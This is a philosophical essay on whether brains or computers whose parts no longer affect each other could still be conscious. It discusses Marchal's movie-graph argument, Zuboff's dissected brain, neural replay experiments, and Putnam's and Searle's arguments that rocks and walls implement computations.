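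Marchal objected that if Bostrom were right, nobody could accept an artificial brain without asking how thick its fibres were or how many spare ones it had, in case a cheaper model halved their consciousness. For ordinary hardware this is exaggerated, because a small loss of reliability would mean only a small loss of experience. But neither the patient nor the doctor could detect the loss from anything the patient said or felt, which is a real weakness of Bostrom's idea. Heath found the idea weird but admitted that he couldn't prove it wrong. People who hold the activity view don't need it, because a lucky run involves the same gate activity however unreliable the gates are.

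### What the long odds show

Brent Meeker distrusted the story because the coincidence was so improbable. He asked whether a game of craps would be fair if the dice were loaded to come up six every time, but cosmic rays always happened to strike them so that they came up randomly. Whether a game is fair depends on more than one series of throws, and Meeker thought questions about zombies were similar. He also suspected that people answering them were confusing the very improbable with the impossible.

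The dice are a good comparison for implementation, because a matching run doesn't make scattered gates compute what the computer did, just as a random-looking series of throws doesn't make loaded dice fair. But the low probability of a match only affects what an observer should expect. Someone who watched Alice take her exam would be right to assume that her brain was working, and if he suspected otherwise he could block the rays. He couldn't infer from the odds whether she would be conscious if the coincidence did occur. Heath replied to Meeker that a theory has to cover such cases however unlikely they are, and Blackmon makes the same point about unlikely brains. Such cases may even occur somewhere, since Bostrom notes that with enough attempts we should expect even a very improbable run.

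Papaioannou thought that a proper chain of causes added only reliability. In a reply to Marchal's second post, he imagined a computer with a faulty component that happens to give the right signals because of thermal noise. He thought it would be odd to say that this computer was only pretending to run the web browser Firefox. Meeker answered that "running Firefox" could mean either a certain causal process or a certain picture on the screen. Heath then imagined removing the faulty component, and then everything else except the monitor, while noise still lit the right pixels. A monitor alone is not running Firefox, so showing the right picture is not enough.

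An improbable origin doesn't rule out a mind either. A *Boltzmann brain* is a brain that forms when particles happen to come together in the right arrangement. This is extremely unlikely, but once the brain has formed, its neurons make each other fire for as long as it holds together, without any more luck. The scattered gates need fresh luck for every input at every step. Standish missed this difference when he compared Alice to a tornado that assembles a conscious computer from an IBM junkyard, because that computer would keep working after the tornado had gone.

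Heath described something close to a Boltzmann brain. A faulty teleporter destroys him without recording anything, but cosmic rays strike the receiver and happen to make it build an exact copy of him. Heath thought the copy would be conscious because its neurons would affect each other normally. It would only be wrong about its past, for instance if it said it tied its shoes a certain way because of something it learned at age ten. He then imagined this happening every day, then every hour, then every second, until there was only a series of random states that happened to look like him, and he could not see at what point consciousness would stop.

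One natural place to draw the line is the time a neuron takes to affect another, about a millisecond. A copy that lasts an hour has an hour of normal brain activity. If each copy lasts less time than a signal needs to travel from one neuron to the next, no neuron ever affects another, and only the matching states are left. Some signals take longer than others, so the boundary is blurred, but shortening the intervals eventually removes something that computation needs.

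Hal Finney made a similar distinction. He wrote that a brief interruption might not matter if the connections in Alice's brain were still there, but that she would certainly be a zombie if her neurons had never been connected, because no simple program could work out the causal relations among them. Yet he also thought that a detailed recording of a brain could be conscious, because a program could work out the causal relations from the recording. If the unconnected neurons fired exactly as the brain's did, a recording of the firing would be the same for both. Finney's two claims are therefore consistent only if the recording also includes the connections.

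### From luck to a film

Marchal's second stage replaces the lucky particles with a recording. Alice is now dreaming, which lets Marchal ignore her brain's inputs and outputs, because a dreamer is paralysed and almost cut off from her senses. Her brain consists of NOR gates, which output 1 only when both inputs are 0 and, like NAND gates, can be combined to compute any finite logical function. Engineers lay the gates out flat. Where two wires would cross, a few extra gates can carry both signals past each other. Laser beams replace the wires, and the network sits between two glass plates with a special liquid crystal. Whenever light strikes the line between two gates, the crystal sends a beam along it in the right direction.

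While the network runs, Alice dreams that she is talking to a caterpillar on a mushroom, and a high-resolution camera films the network. Later the gates begin to fail. A projector then plays the film onto the network so that light arrives where and when it is needed. Marchal argues that if Alice stayed conscious during the exam, she must stay conscious now. Once every gate has failed, only a film of her brain's activity remains.

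The film works every time, so improbability is no longer an objection. But it does not restore what Alice lost when her gates failed. It has the same role as the controller with its fixed list, so someone who denied that she was conscious during the exam can, for the same reason, deny that she is dreaming now.

Heath asked whether the projected light still triggered anything in the network, or whether Marchal could just as well point the projector somewhere else. If the light drives working gates, the same parts go through the same states as before, so a defender of the activity view could accept that there is a dream. If the gates no longer work, the light only makes a moving picture on a sheet of glass, and the glass is not doing what the network did, so the defender could deny that there is a dream.

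Heath preferred a version based on Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell turns on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. A computer runs a grid large enough to contain conscious creatures and stores every state. It then copies the stored states back into the grid in order, without applying the rule. Heath thought this was no more likely to create consciousness than flipping through printed pages. He then supposed that the computer applies the rule to half the cells and looks up the rest, so some creature has half its brain computed and half replayed.

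Meeker saw no relevant difference between the original run and the replay. He said that even in the original run, the program and the processor physically change the cells, not the neighbouring cells, so it should not matter whether the processor calculates a state or looks it up. But switching one cell on by hand can change its neighbours in the original run and never in the replay, so the cells' states depend on each other only in the original run.

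### Only the film

Marchal (2008), in *MGA 3*, argues that the film cannot be conscious. His principle is that removing something a process never uses makes no difference to the process. If a car breaks down only above 90 miles an hour and its owner never drives faster than 80, the fault doesn't affect him. If Alice will not use three particular neurons during an exam, surgeons can remove them beforehand without changing her experience. Marchal applies this principle to the projection. Nobody has to watch it, and if part of the screen is replaced by a hole, the same light still enters and leaves that region. The hole can be as large as the screen, so the screen is unnecessary. He then uses the same reasoning to make holes in the film until none of it is left, at which point Alice's dream would depend on the projection of nothing.

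In his second argument, people on a planet set up the frames of a film beside a railway, with a lamp behind each frame. Passengers going past at the right speed see 24 frames a second. Since nobody has to watch, the train can be empty. An empty train contributes nothing, so it can stay at the station, and the lamps can be off. The experience, which was supposed to depend on physical activity, would then depend on a row of still pictures.

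Marchal concludes that anyone who accepts mechanism has to give up the activity view. He thinks consciousness belongs to the computation itself, as a mathematical object, and that a brain only makes it more likely that a consciousness can show itself to others. He then argues that physics must ultimately come from the mathematics of computation.

Cutting holes in the film is the least convincing step. Alice's three neurons were idle, but the parts of the film that Marchal removes were shaping the light. Standish objected that a film with enough holes in it would no longer be a film of anything conscious. Abram Demski imagined Alice living in a cave all her life, with bread and water thrown down to her and nobody checking whether she eats. She makes no difference to anyone outside, but that does not mean she could be removed without loss to her. Demski also thought that if a recording ran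 part of her brain, she would be partly conscious, because only that part would have lost the ability to respond differently.

The railway example has a similar weakness. When the train stops and the lamps go out, the physical activity has changed, so the activity view no longer implies that there is an experience. A defender of this view has to explain why she accepted the earlier steps, but she doesn't have to accept Marchal's step to the still pictures.

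Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, looks instead at the film's origin. The film exists only because the network once ran, and he suggests that Alice's experience belongs to that run, so showing the film later does not create another experience at the time and place of the showing. (He has a separate reply that depends on the existence of many worlds.) His suggestion is plausible for a recording, but it can't explain the scattered gates, which match the computer's run without being a copy of it.

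Marchal's own conclusion doesn't support the idea that the scattered gates are conscious, because he rejects the activity view, which was the reason to think their matching run might be enough for consciousness. Someone could instead avoid his contradiction by keeping the activity view and denying that consciousness requires computation. They could then say that Alice was conscious throughout the exam, but they would have to say the same about Resch's field of gates.

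## Taking a brain apart neuron by neuron

*The Story of a Brain* (1981), by Arnold Zuboff, a philosopher at University College London, describes scientists who deliberately take a brain apart, whereas Alice's gates broke by accident. At each stage, the scientists argue that what they are about to give up cannot matter.

A disease is destroying a rich young man's body but sparing his nervous system. His scientist friends put his brain in a bath of nutrients and connect it to a machine that can make its neurons fire in any pattern. They believe what they call the neural theory of experience, which says that the pattern of activity in a person's brain determines what he experiences. They disagree about whether the activity causes the experience or is the experience. Either way, they expect that making his neurons fire as they would if he were looking through a hole in a frozen pond will give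 him that experience.

One night a drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. Healing would take two months, so one of the scientists, Bert, suggests running a tiny wire across the gap for each broken connection. A colleague called Cassander objects that the friends already treat a body and a pond as merely the usual way of producing the right activity, and are now treating the closeness of the hemispheres the same way. He asks how they know that a single experience doesn't require that closeness. They reply by asking whether the hemispheres would know that they were connected by wires. The parts of the brain responsible for speech or thought would not register the change, and if someone attached a mouth, the young man would say that he was enjoying himself.

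This is a good answer for the wires, because every neuron still affects the neurons it used to affect, so the brain keeps its functional organisation. Someone then points out that the wires will slow the signals between the hemispheres and garble the pattern, as would radio. Bert proposes fitting each hemisphere with a cartridge that follows a prewritten program to play in the impulses that hemisphere would have received from the other. The timing will be perfect because nothing has to cross the gap. Cassander protests that they are now giving up causal connection, and he gets the same answer, that a neuron cannot register whether an impulse came from a wire or a program.

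The delay is a poor reason for this step. Blackmon points out that fibre-optic signals travel much faster than neural ones, so a long cable could carry a signal as quickly as a short connection in the brain. The scientists could have corrected the timing and kept the causal connection. They drop the connection because they think it makes no difference, but this makes their friend's hemispheres much more like the scattered gates.

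Once each hemisphere has its own program, the two programs don't seem to need to run at the same time. Neither hemisphere can register when the other is active, so the two laboratories can run their halves of an experience on different days. The hemispheres can't register which way they are facing either, so their layout doesn't need to be preserved.

### One firing of each neuron

Ten centuries later, billions of people want to take part, and their predecessors have divided the brain until each neuron has its own bath, cartridge and attendant. Oddly, everyone now assumes that the neurons must fire in the right order at the right moments, although the original scientists had decided that this didn't matter for the hemispheres. Zuboff's narrator suggests that programming would have become absurd without it. But the timing condition can be rejected with the same question that was used to reject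 the others. If nothing reaches a neuron from its old neighbour, it cannot register that the neighbour fired three milliseconds ago. So either the timing doesn't matter, or an experience can depend on something that no neuron registers.

An attendant named Spoilar follows the reasoning to its end. When his neuron wears out, he swaps it for another just like it. Nobody minds, because a living brain constantly replaces the matter in its neurons. Even if replacing every neuron produced a different experiencer, as some people had worried it might, somebody would still be having the same experience.

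Then a neighbour's bath breaks five minutes before the neuron in it is due to fire. Spoilar notices that his own neuron is of the same type. He could carry it over, fire it in place of the neighbour's and bring it back for its own turn. But since position doesn't matter, it can fire where it is, once for each experience. By the same reasoning, a single neuron of each type could do all the firing for its type. And since a neuron cannot detect repetition or the order of its firings, one firing of each type would be enough for every experience that anyone could have. Such firings happen all the time in ordinary heads, so the project was never needed.

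Another character, also called Spoilar, reaches a similar result while preserving the timing. He leaves his neuron in the middle of a chain of others and arranges for an impulse travelling along the chain to reach it exactly when its program requires. The neuron is now part of two patterns, one connected causally and the other only by timing. Later, vandals kill many of the neurons. As he watches the attendants bending over the damaged baths, he realises that each of their heads holds billions of neurons, with perhaps millions of each type firing at any moment, so the firings the program requires are already happening there.

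His reasoning works even better for logic gates, because a NAND gate's truth table has only four rows. Suppose a building full of payroll computers contains far more NAND gates than the brain simulation uses. At nearly every step, enough of them will be on each row to match every gate in the simulation. If it doesn't matter which gates do the matching from one step to the next, the toothache is occurring in the payroll computers, even without lucky cosmic rays.

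Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, who published the story in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981), ask whether a similar argument would show that there is no need for books, since printers could print the alphabet just once, or only one letter, or one dot. They also mention the logician Raymond Smullyan's method of learning the piano by practising each note separately, perhaps spending a month on middle C. They think both ideas leave out how the parts are organised in time and space. This is a good reply to the idea that one firing of each type is enough, but it doesn't show that the parts must affect one another. The letters in a book have to be in the right order, but no letter causes the next, so someone who thinks a pattern of activation is enough for experience could use the same comparison.

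Hofstadter and Dennett also complain that Zuboff says very little about the cartridges. They imagine cartridges that supply television sets with ten channels of invented but realistic programmes after every station has shut down. Inventing all of it without filming anything would be an enormous task, and they doubt that anything but the real world contains enough information to do it. This objection counts against a program written from scratch, but not against a recording of a real brain or a match that occurs by luck.

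### A theory that removes its own evidence

Both Spoilars are alarmed by their conclusion. People had believed the neural theory because of what they learned from studying brains, and they learned all of it through experiences. If one firing of each type of neuron produces every possible experience, it also produces the experience of reading a convincing neuroscience textbook, whether or not brains work as the textbook describes. The first Spoilar complains that physiology provides "so cheaply for so much experience" that nobody can tell which experiences are of the physical world.

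The theory could still be true, but anyone who accepts it loses her reasons for accepting it. An observation supports a theory only if it is more likely on that theory than on its rivals. If every possible experience occurs however the world is arranged, having one of them is no evidence about the arrangement. Spoilar concludes that at least some of Cassander's conditions must hold, but he doesn't say which. Requiring the right timing would stop the first Spoilar's argument. The second Spoilar's argument already keeps the right timing, so stopping it requires either causal connection or a rule that the same neurons must supply the pattern throughout.

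### Blackmon's dilemma

Blackmon asks the same question about a brain whose neurons are isolated from each other while a master computer makes each one fire. The computer needs to do little computation, and Blackmon compares it to the cylinder of a music box. He calls the result a *de-integrated brain* and asks whether it has the experience that the intact brain would have had. He thinks either answer leads to problems.

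Suppose the brain stays conscious when its neurons are separated, because a pattern of activation is enough. It would then still be conscious with its neurons spread from Mars to Venus and drifting past each other. Now add a spare neuron that fires exactly as one of the originals does. The collection that includes the spare instead of the original has the same pattern, so there are two conscious collections that share all their neurons but one. With a spare for each of only 100 neurons, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ such collections, or about 10³⁰.

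The spare neurons could come from another de-integrated brain or still be working in someone's head. Blackmon says the master computer only helps us imagine these collections, which exist without it. Parts of many people's brains would then already be combining to form further minds. He calls this a limited form of panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. It becomes less limited if anything that behaves like a neuron can replace one.

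How limited it is depends on how long the match has to last. Human heads contain roughly 7 × 10²⁰ neurons. If a neuron fires at random about five times a second, and a match has to be exact to the millisecond, we should expect some other human neuron to match it for about a second and a half. If it fires fifty times a second, we should expect a match for about a quarter of a second. So a minute-long toothache is unlikely to occur in a fixed collection of other people's neurons. But if neurons can be swapped as freely as Zuboff's attendants swap theirs, a new collection can take over every second.

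Blackmon doesn't think these results refute the idea, because they involve no contradiction, science could never detect such minds if they existed, and the alternatives might be even stranger. Zuboff's argument gives a reason other than strangeness to reject the idea. If brief experiences occur all over the place in passing collections of neurons, then a moment of seeming to remember the evidence about brains could be one of them.

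Now suppose the de-integrated brain has no experience because experience requires a spread of activation. Whether there is experience then depends on where each signal came from, even though a neuron responds only to the signal that reaches it. Blackmon says this makes consciousness look like "nothing but magic". He compares it to becoming a widow. When a man dies in New York, his wife in San Francisco becomes a widow, but nothing in her body changes at that moment, and nobody could tell she was a widow by examining her body alone.

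He adds a case in which the neurons never leave the head. The computer drives them all, with barriers between them, then removes the barriers and stops its signals at the same instant. The neurons then drive each other. On this view, the person suddenly wakes up, although no neuron behaves differently than it would have anyway.

Blackmon considers the reply that signals from a neighbouring neuron and signals from a computer might always differ in some tiny physical way. But a defender of this reply would have to explain why differences too small to affect any neuron's firing should matter to experience.

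### Differences that no single neuron shows

Comparing the brain to the widow is misleading, because neurons are parts of a brain and her husband was never part of her. The brain is more like the couple, which has changed a great deal. In *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, Mørch (2019) calls a property *intrinsic* if a thing's having it is not even partly a matter of how things are outside that thing. Someone's height is intrinsic, but being the tallest person in the room is not, because a taller person might walk in. She counts a property as intrinsic to a whole when it depends on relations among the whole's own parts. By that standard, whether a brain's neurons affect each other is an intrinsic fact about the brain, though not about any single neuron.

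Blackmon is right that the intact brain and the de-integrated brain match neuron for neuron, but that doesn't mean they match as wholes. The XOR and OR circuits contain the same gates and are still different circuits. Whether parts form a circuit depends on how they are related, so we shouldn't expect to find out by inspecting them one at a time.

The charge of magic also applies to the view that a pattern is enough. A pattern includes timing, such as one neuron firing three milliseconds after another, and in a de-integrated brain this timing leaves no trace in either neuron. A person who thinks experience cannot depend on anything that leaves no trace in any individual neuron must reject timing as well as causation, and she ends up with the first Spoilar. If she keeps timing, she accepts that relations can matter and needs another reason to exclude causal ones.

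The waking case is less sudden than Blackmon makes it sound. At the instant the barriers disappear, no signal has yet passed from one neuron to another, so there is no reason for the person to be conscious yet. Experience could begin only as the signals travelled. There would also be physical changes between the neurons, where chemical messengers would take over work that the computer had been doing. It is still odd that she would have no sense of waking up. Her neurons would behave as if she had been awake all along, and if asked, she would say that she had been.

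Computing XOR also depends on causal relations among parts, so such dependence isn't mysterious in general. The drawback of tying experience to these relations is that if experience requires a spread of activation, it can be absent for one lucky minute without changing what any neuron does, including the neurons that control speech. That doesn't make experience useless in general, because in an ordinary brain the spread of activation makes the neurons fire as they do.

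A harder problem for the spread view is that it still allows overlapping minds. If we consider all of an intact brain except one neuron, we still have a network through which activity spreads, and it is hard to see why that network shouldn't be conscious too. There would then be billions of minds in one head, each missing a different neuron. Mørch argues that on almost any theory of consciousness, either minds overlap in this way, consciousness depends on things outside the conscious system, or consciousness isn't made up of anything more basic.

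Integrated information theory, which measures how far a system's parts constrain one another, counts only the most integrated of several overlapping systems as conscious. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, objects that a system could then be conscious while an exact physical duplicate of it was not. Requiring activation to spread through a system avoids the most extravagant consequence, minds assembled from neurons in different people's heads, but it doesn't explain where an ordinary mind begins and ends.

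Blackmon speculates that a mind consists of the neurons together with the signals between them, or even of the signals alone. The de-integrated brain would then be missing some of its parts, and there would be nothing magical about its lack of experience. But the master computer sends signals too. The suggestion works only if signals between neurons count as part of the mind and signals from the computer don't, so it still depends on a causal relation among the neurons.

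### Recording a brain and playing it back

The neuroscientists Gidon and colleagues retell Zuboff's story using laboratory techniques. They start from the hypothesis that consciousness is caused by action potentials, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal. In their version, a participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every action potential in her brain. The experimenters then do three things to her, asking after each one whether she experiences green.

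In the first step, they replay the recording into every neuron through a *voltage clamp*, an amplifier that injects whatever current is needed to hold the cell at a chosen voltage. The neurons then follow the recording regardless of the signals they receive from other neurons, like the broken gates with forced outputs. This already works on a tiny scale. In experiments on the squid's giant synapse, a replayed pulse in one cell produced almost exactly the same response in the next cell as the original pulse had.

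In the second step, the participant's synapses contain receptors that shut when light falls on them. The experimenters shine light on her brain, which disconnects all its neurons from each other, while the clamps keep their firing the same. Switching off the light would reconnect the neurons.

In the third step, surgeons cut her visual cortex free from the rest of her brain, keep it alive, and replay the recording into both pieces, first with the cortex in place and then with it moved away. If she still experiences green, further cuts should make no difference either, and enough of them would leave a brain of scattered single neurons.

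Gidon and colleagues ask the reader to answer consistently across the steps. The clamps had already stopped the neurons from influencing each other's firing in the first step, so blocking the synapses and cutting the tissue have no further effect on their firing. Someone who says the participant loses her experience when the light comes on must think chemical events at the synapses matter in their own right. Someone who says she loses it only when the visual cortex moves away must think distance matters. Most of the disagreement should therefore be about the first step. Anyone who says she doesn't have the experience at that step has rejected the hypothesis that action potentials are enough, and Gidon and colleagues note that this fits poorly with the importance neuroscientists usually give to firing.

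They then work out what existing theories of consciousness imply about the three steps.

| Theory | What it ties consciousness to | Verdict of Gidon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch's theory | Firing of particular neurons | Survives all three steps |
| Recurrent processing theory | Feedback between areas of the cortex | Nothing in the theory implies a loss |
| Global neuronal workspace theory | Broadcasting of information across the brain | Need not end, though supporters may doubt the second and third steps |
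| Higher-order thought theory | The brain's processing of its own mental states | Need not end, with the same doubt |
| Zeki's micro-consciousness theory | Activity in separate regions, which later binds together | Need not end, and the removed visual cortex may have its own experience of green |
| Dendritic integration theory | Combination of signals inside certain cortical neurons | No verdict |
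| Electromagnetic field theories | The brain's electrical field | May change or end at the third step |
| Searle's biological naturalism | The right causal powers of brain tissue | Left open |
| Integrated information theory | All the ways the neurons could affect each other | Ends at the first step |

Dendritic integration theory is their own, and they admit that it doesn't settle the matter. The other verdicts are their readings of other people's theories, and some are open to dispute. They say that the patterns of global broadcasting could be replayed exactly. But broadcasting means making information in one place available to many others. Under the clamps, electrodes produce the activity in the receiving areas, and would produce the same activity if the sending area were dead. A supporter of the workspace theory can reasonably say that nothing has been broadcast. Their reading of feedback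 is open to the same objection, because feedback is one area's influence on another. *Does neural computation feel like something?*, a later paper from the same group, is closer to this reading, because it treats replay as changing a system's functional organisation.

Gidon and colleagues accept that a theory could avoid the conclusion that a scattered brain is conscious by requiring that neurons affect each other. But they ask whether this requirement would have any justification apart from avoiding that awkward conclusion. If experimenters recorded the activity of every muscle cell in a heart and replayed it into the same cells, the heart would still pump blood, even though its cells were no longer triggering each other. A stomach would also still digest food under replay. Gidon and colleagues ask why the brain should be the one organ whose activity stops doing its job when it is replayed.

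The heart comparison works well for the first step but doesn't help with the third, since a heart whose cells are in separate dishes can't pump blood. Even at the first step, what it shows depends on which of the heart's functions we choose. A heart driven by a recording still pumps blood, but it doesn't speed up when its owner climbs the stairs, because the recording has replaced its ability to respond. Consciousness should survive the replay if it is like pumping, which the right activity produces whatever triggers it, but not if it is more like adjusting to demand. The comparison doesn't settle which of these consciousness resembles, but it does show that requiring causal relations among the neurons is a substantial claim that needs its own defence.

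This is all a thought experiment, since nobody has recorded or replayed a whole human brain. The largest electrode array Gidon and colleagues could cite in 2022 had 65,536 channels, less than one for every million neurons in the brain. In a later paper, they say that replay in large numbers of human neurons is not currently feasible, and they describe the scattered brain as a *reductio ad absurdum*, a consequence meant to discredit the assumption that led to it. *The Neural Replay Thought Experiment* extends the method by varying the physical form of the recorded pattern, and uses it to expose readers' hidden assumptions about mind and matter.

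### What the participant would say

The participant presses the button in all three steps, but this isn't evidence that she sees green. The light blocks the synapses in her brain but not the connections to her spinal cord, so the replayed motor neurons still move her finger. They would do so even if surgeons had removed the rest of her brain.

The young man's speech in Zuboff's story has the same defect. When wires join the hemispheres, what he says depends on both of them. After cartridges replace the wires, the hemisphere that controls speech receives the right impulses even if the other one is dead, so his report that he is enjoying himself shows that the cartridge is working.

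Reports are stronger evidence when the brain producing them could have produced different ones. In *What Is a Mind?*, a later paper, Zuboff imagines that surgeons replace someone's visual cortex with a gadget that has the same effects on the rest of the brain. He argues that the person's vision must stay the same, because if it could change, we couldn't justify our certainty that she will never complain about the change. Like Papaioannou in the discussion of Alice, he thinks her vision would stay the same even if the gadget were an empty shell giving off random impulses that happened to be the right ones.

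But Zuboff doesn't extend this to a shell that replaces the whole brain. Even if the shell's random impulses happened to move the body exactly as a normal person would move, he says there would be no mind, "only show", because no mental functions would be operating behind the movements. If a shell replaced one hemisphere, he thinks the other hemisphere would have the mistaken impression that everything was normal.

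His explanation of why functions matter also bears on the spread brain. He uses the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to flip between two orientations. To see it one way, he suggests, is to be ready to describe it, trace its front face and imagine objects resting on it accordingly. A brain whose neurons each follow a cartridge isn't ready to do anything except what the cartridges make it do. By this account, it would be hard to say the young man was still seeing the pond.

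Some writers appeal to the subject's own point of view instead of her behaviour. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) points out that no first-person experiment could reveal whether natural or artificial inputs were producing one's neural states. This is plausible for someone with a working brain and artificial inputs. Under a complete replay, though, the subject can't run any experiment, because the recording has already fixed whatever she seems to ask herself and conclude. She would fail to notice a difference whether or not she was having an experience.

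Gidon and colleagues hope for evidence from visual implants. Electrodes in the visual cortex already let some blind people see shapes and colours. If experience requires neurons to affect each other, adding electrodes should make vision worse once the device has taken over too much of the cortex. Zuboff's shell shows why a patient's report could not confirm this prediction. As long as the stimulated cortex sends the right signals onward, the areas that control speech will receive what they would have received from normal vision, and the patient will say that she sees well. If she complained, the most likely explanation would be that the device was sending the wrong signals.

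## Finding a computation in a rock or in random events

Each of the scattered gates stands for one particular gate in the computer, so a match takes incredible luck. It takes much less luck if an observer can choose which gates to count after seeing what happened.

Suppose fair coin tosses set all eighty inputs of forty NAND gates with no wires between them. The observer then picks four gates to stand for N1, N2, N3 and OUT, the gates of the exclusive-or (XOR) circuit. She can do this in 40 × 39 × 38 × 37 = 2,193,360 ways. Each has a 1 in 256 chance of matching the circuit's run when A is 1 and B is 0, so she can expect about 8,568 matches. A rough count gives a similar figure. The run needs one gate that received 1 and 0, one that received 1 and 1, and two that received 0 and 1. About ten of the forty gates will have received each pair, which gives about 10 × 10 × 10 × 9 = 9,000 matches.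 If she repeats the coin tosses, only about one set in 6,000 will contain no match.

She can expect another 8,568 matches for each of the other three rows of the XOR table. The field therefore seems to be computing XOR for all four pairs of inputs at once, with the same gates in several roles. A gate that received two 1s can be N2 when A is 1 and B is 0, N3 when A is 0 and B is 1, and either N1 or OUT when A and B are both 1, so its output can be the final answer in one group of gates and an intermediate step in another.

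If she has to keep the same choice at every step, the matches soon fail. Only about 33 choices will match for two steps in a row, and she will probably find none that match for three. Over ten steps a gate can receive about a million different sequences of input pairs, so she would need a few million gates to be fairly sure of finding the sequences she wants. For a thousand steps she would need about 10⁶⁰² gates, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But if she can choose again at every step, forty gates will nearly always be enough.

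Counting bits helps explain this. Specifying an ordered choice of four gates from forty takes about 21 bits, and matching one step of the run takes 8, so one choice is enough for two steps (16 bits) but not three (24 bits). If she chooses again at every step, each choice adds 21 bits, and the list of her choices ends up longer than the run she claims to have found.

### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam gave the observer even more freedom by letting her decide what counts as a state. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary open physical system carries out every *finite-state automaton*, an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a table that gives the next state. He began with automata that have no inputs, so each state always has the same successor. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) goes through the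 construction using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07.

Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from natural clocks are always reaching it. Even a rock that looks inert therefore changes slightly from one minute to the next. Let s1 be the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Since the rock never repeats a state, no two of these sets overlap.

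Putnam considers an automaton that alternates between states A and B. He defines one physical state of the rock as "being in s1, s3, s5 or s7" and labels it A, and defines another as "being in s2, s4 or s6" and labels it B. For those seven minutes the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton does. Grouping and labeling the states differently would make the rock match an automaton that cycles through three states.

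| Minute beginning | Rock is in | Label for the two-state automaton | Label for the three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | A |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | B |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | C |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | A |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | B |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | C |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | A |

The same method works for the brain simulation with a toothache if we treat each complete state of the computer as one state of a huge automaton and divide the time finely enough. If carrying out a computation requires only this, and carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, then the rock has a toothache, along with every other experience a computer could have. Putnam did not believe this, and concluded that computational functionalism could not be the foundation for a theory of mind.

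The labels don't change from minute to minute. Because the rock never repeats a state, a single fixed list can have a separate entry for every moment. One could object that "being in s1, s3, s5 or s7" is not a natural state of a rock. Chalmers does not rely on this because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support the objection.

### A wall and a meteor shower

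*Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990) reached a similar result without a detailed construction. Searle argued that, on the usual textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any program that a brain runs.

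Searle contrasts computers with carburettors. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. A computer needs only something that people can treat as 0s and 1s, and philosophers had described gates made of cats, mice and cheese. Searle accepts that a stricter definition of computation, requiring the right causal relations among a program's states, could probably rule out the claim that the wall is running WordStar. He doesn't think this would solve the deeper problem, which is that nothing is a 0 or a 1 until somebody interprets it that way.

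He is right that we choose the labels. If an engineer swaps 0 and 1 everywhere in the four-gate circuit, each NAND gate becomes a NOR gate, and the circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are the same. But whether forcing N1 changes OUT depends on the wires, not on what she calls the two voltages. So a computational theory of consciousness could be about the pattern of dependence that stays the same when the labels are swapped, and the interpretation of the symbols would not matter.

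In *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, the computer scientist Lanier lets the observer choose the design of the computer. He imagines measuring the paths of the meteors in a meteor shower, which produces a long string of numbers. A computer's code is also a string of numbers, and computers of different designs would run the same string as different programs. One might calculate taxes and another racetrack odds. He argues that with enough searching, one could find a design that runs the meteor data as a program equivalent to a person's brain. He thinks it would be cheating to build in a table that converts the data into a known brain program, and he compares searching without one to cracking an enormous code.

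People may object that somebody still has to build this computer. Lanier answers by searching for a special one, called Ralph, that reads the meteor data as a set of brains, their surroundings and a simulated copy of Ralph named Fred. Switching Ralph off has no effect on the meteors, so if the brains were in the meteor shower all along, they should still be there. Lanier concludes that computers exist only for beings who already have experience and can interpret things as computers, so computation can't produce experience.

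While Ralph is running, though, the states of its circuits depend on each other. Switching Ralph off stops the circuits and leaves only a list of numbers and some falling rocks. Lanier replies in a note that the meteors are causally linked too, because each one's gravity pulls on the others. This is true but not enough, because if someone nudged one meteor, the others would change course slightly, but nothing would make their new paths decode into what the brain would have done next.

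### States that never came up

An automaton's table contains rules such as "if the machine is in state A, it goes to state B". In his reply to Putnam, Chalmers takes such a rule to mean that the machine would go to B however it came to be in A. The rock fails this condition in two ways.

First, the rock's actual transitions were not reliable. The rock went from s1 to s2 in that day's conditions, but a passing lorry or a gust of wind might have sent it into a state with no label. Putnam argued that an all-knowing being could work out the rock's next state from its present one, but he also let this being know what would reach the rock from outside during the next minute. Chalmers says the being may not use this information, because the present state is meant to determine the next one.

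The second failure is that Putnam's labels cover only the states that occur during the run. Suppose the table also says that C leads to D and D leads to E, but the run includes only A and B. Then nothing in the rock corresponds to C, D or E. Putnam has matched what Chalmers calls a *trace*, the series of states on a single run, but an automaton also includes states and transitions that a particular run may not reach. The scattered gates have both of these failures.

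Putnam had already objected that claims about what would have happened depend on a vague idea of which possible situations are most similar to the actual one. Chalmers says that his condition doesn't need this comparison because it covers all or nearly all situations in which the system is in state A, much as a law of gravity covers all pairs of bodies with mass.

He then shows that a rock can meet even this stricter condition if the automaton has no inputs. The rock needs a *clock*, a part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whichever position someone puts it, as a mark on a rock does. With the dial in position 1, we label the clock's successive states with the states of the automaton's actual run. If the run leaves out some state C, we turn the dial to position 2 and label the clock's states there with C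 and the states that should follow it. We continue until every state of the automaton has a place. Each labelled state then reliably leads to the right successor, including the states that never came up in the actual run. So anything with a dial and a clock that never runs out of new states implements every finite-state automaton without inputs.

Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, not that rocks have minds. Each state of such an automaton leads to only one other, so its whole table of transitions amounts to a few lines and loops. He says a wind-up toy or a videotape of his life could follow such a line without being a cognitive system.

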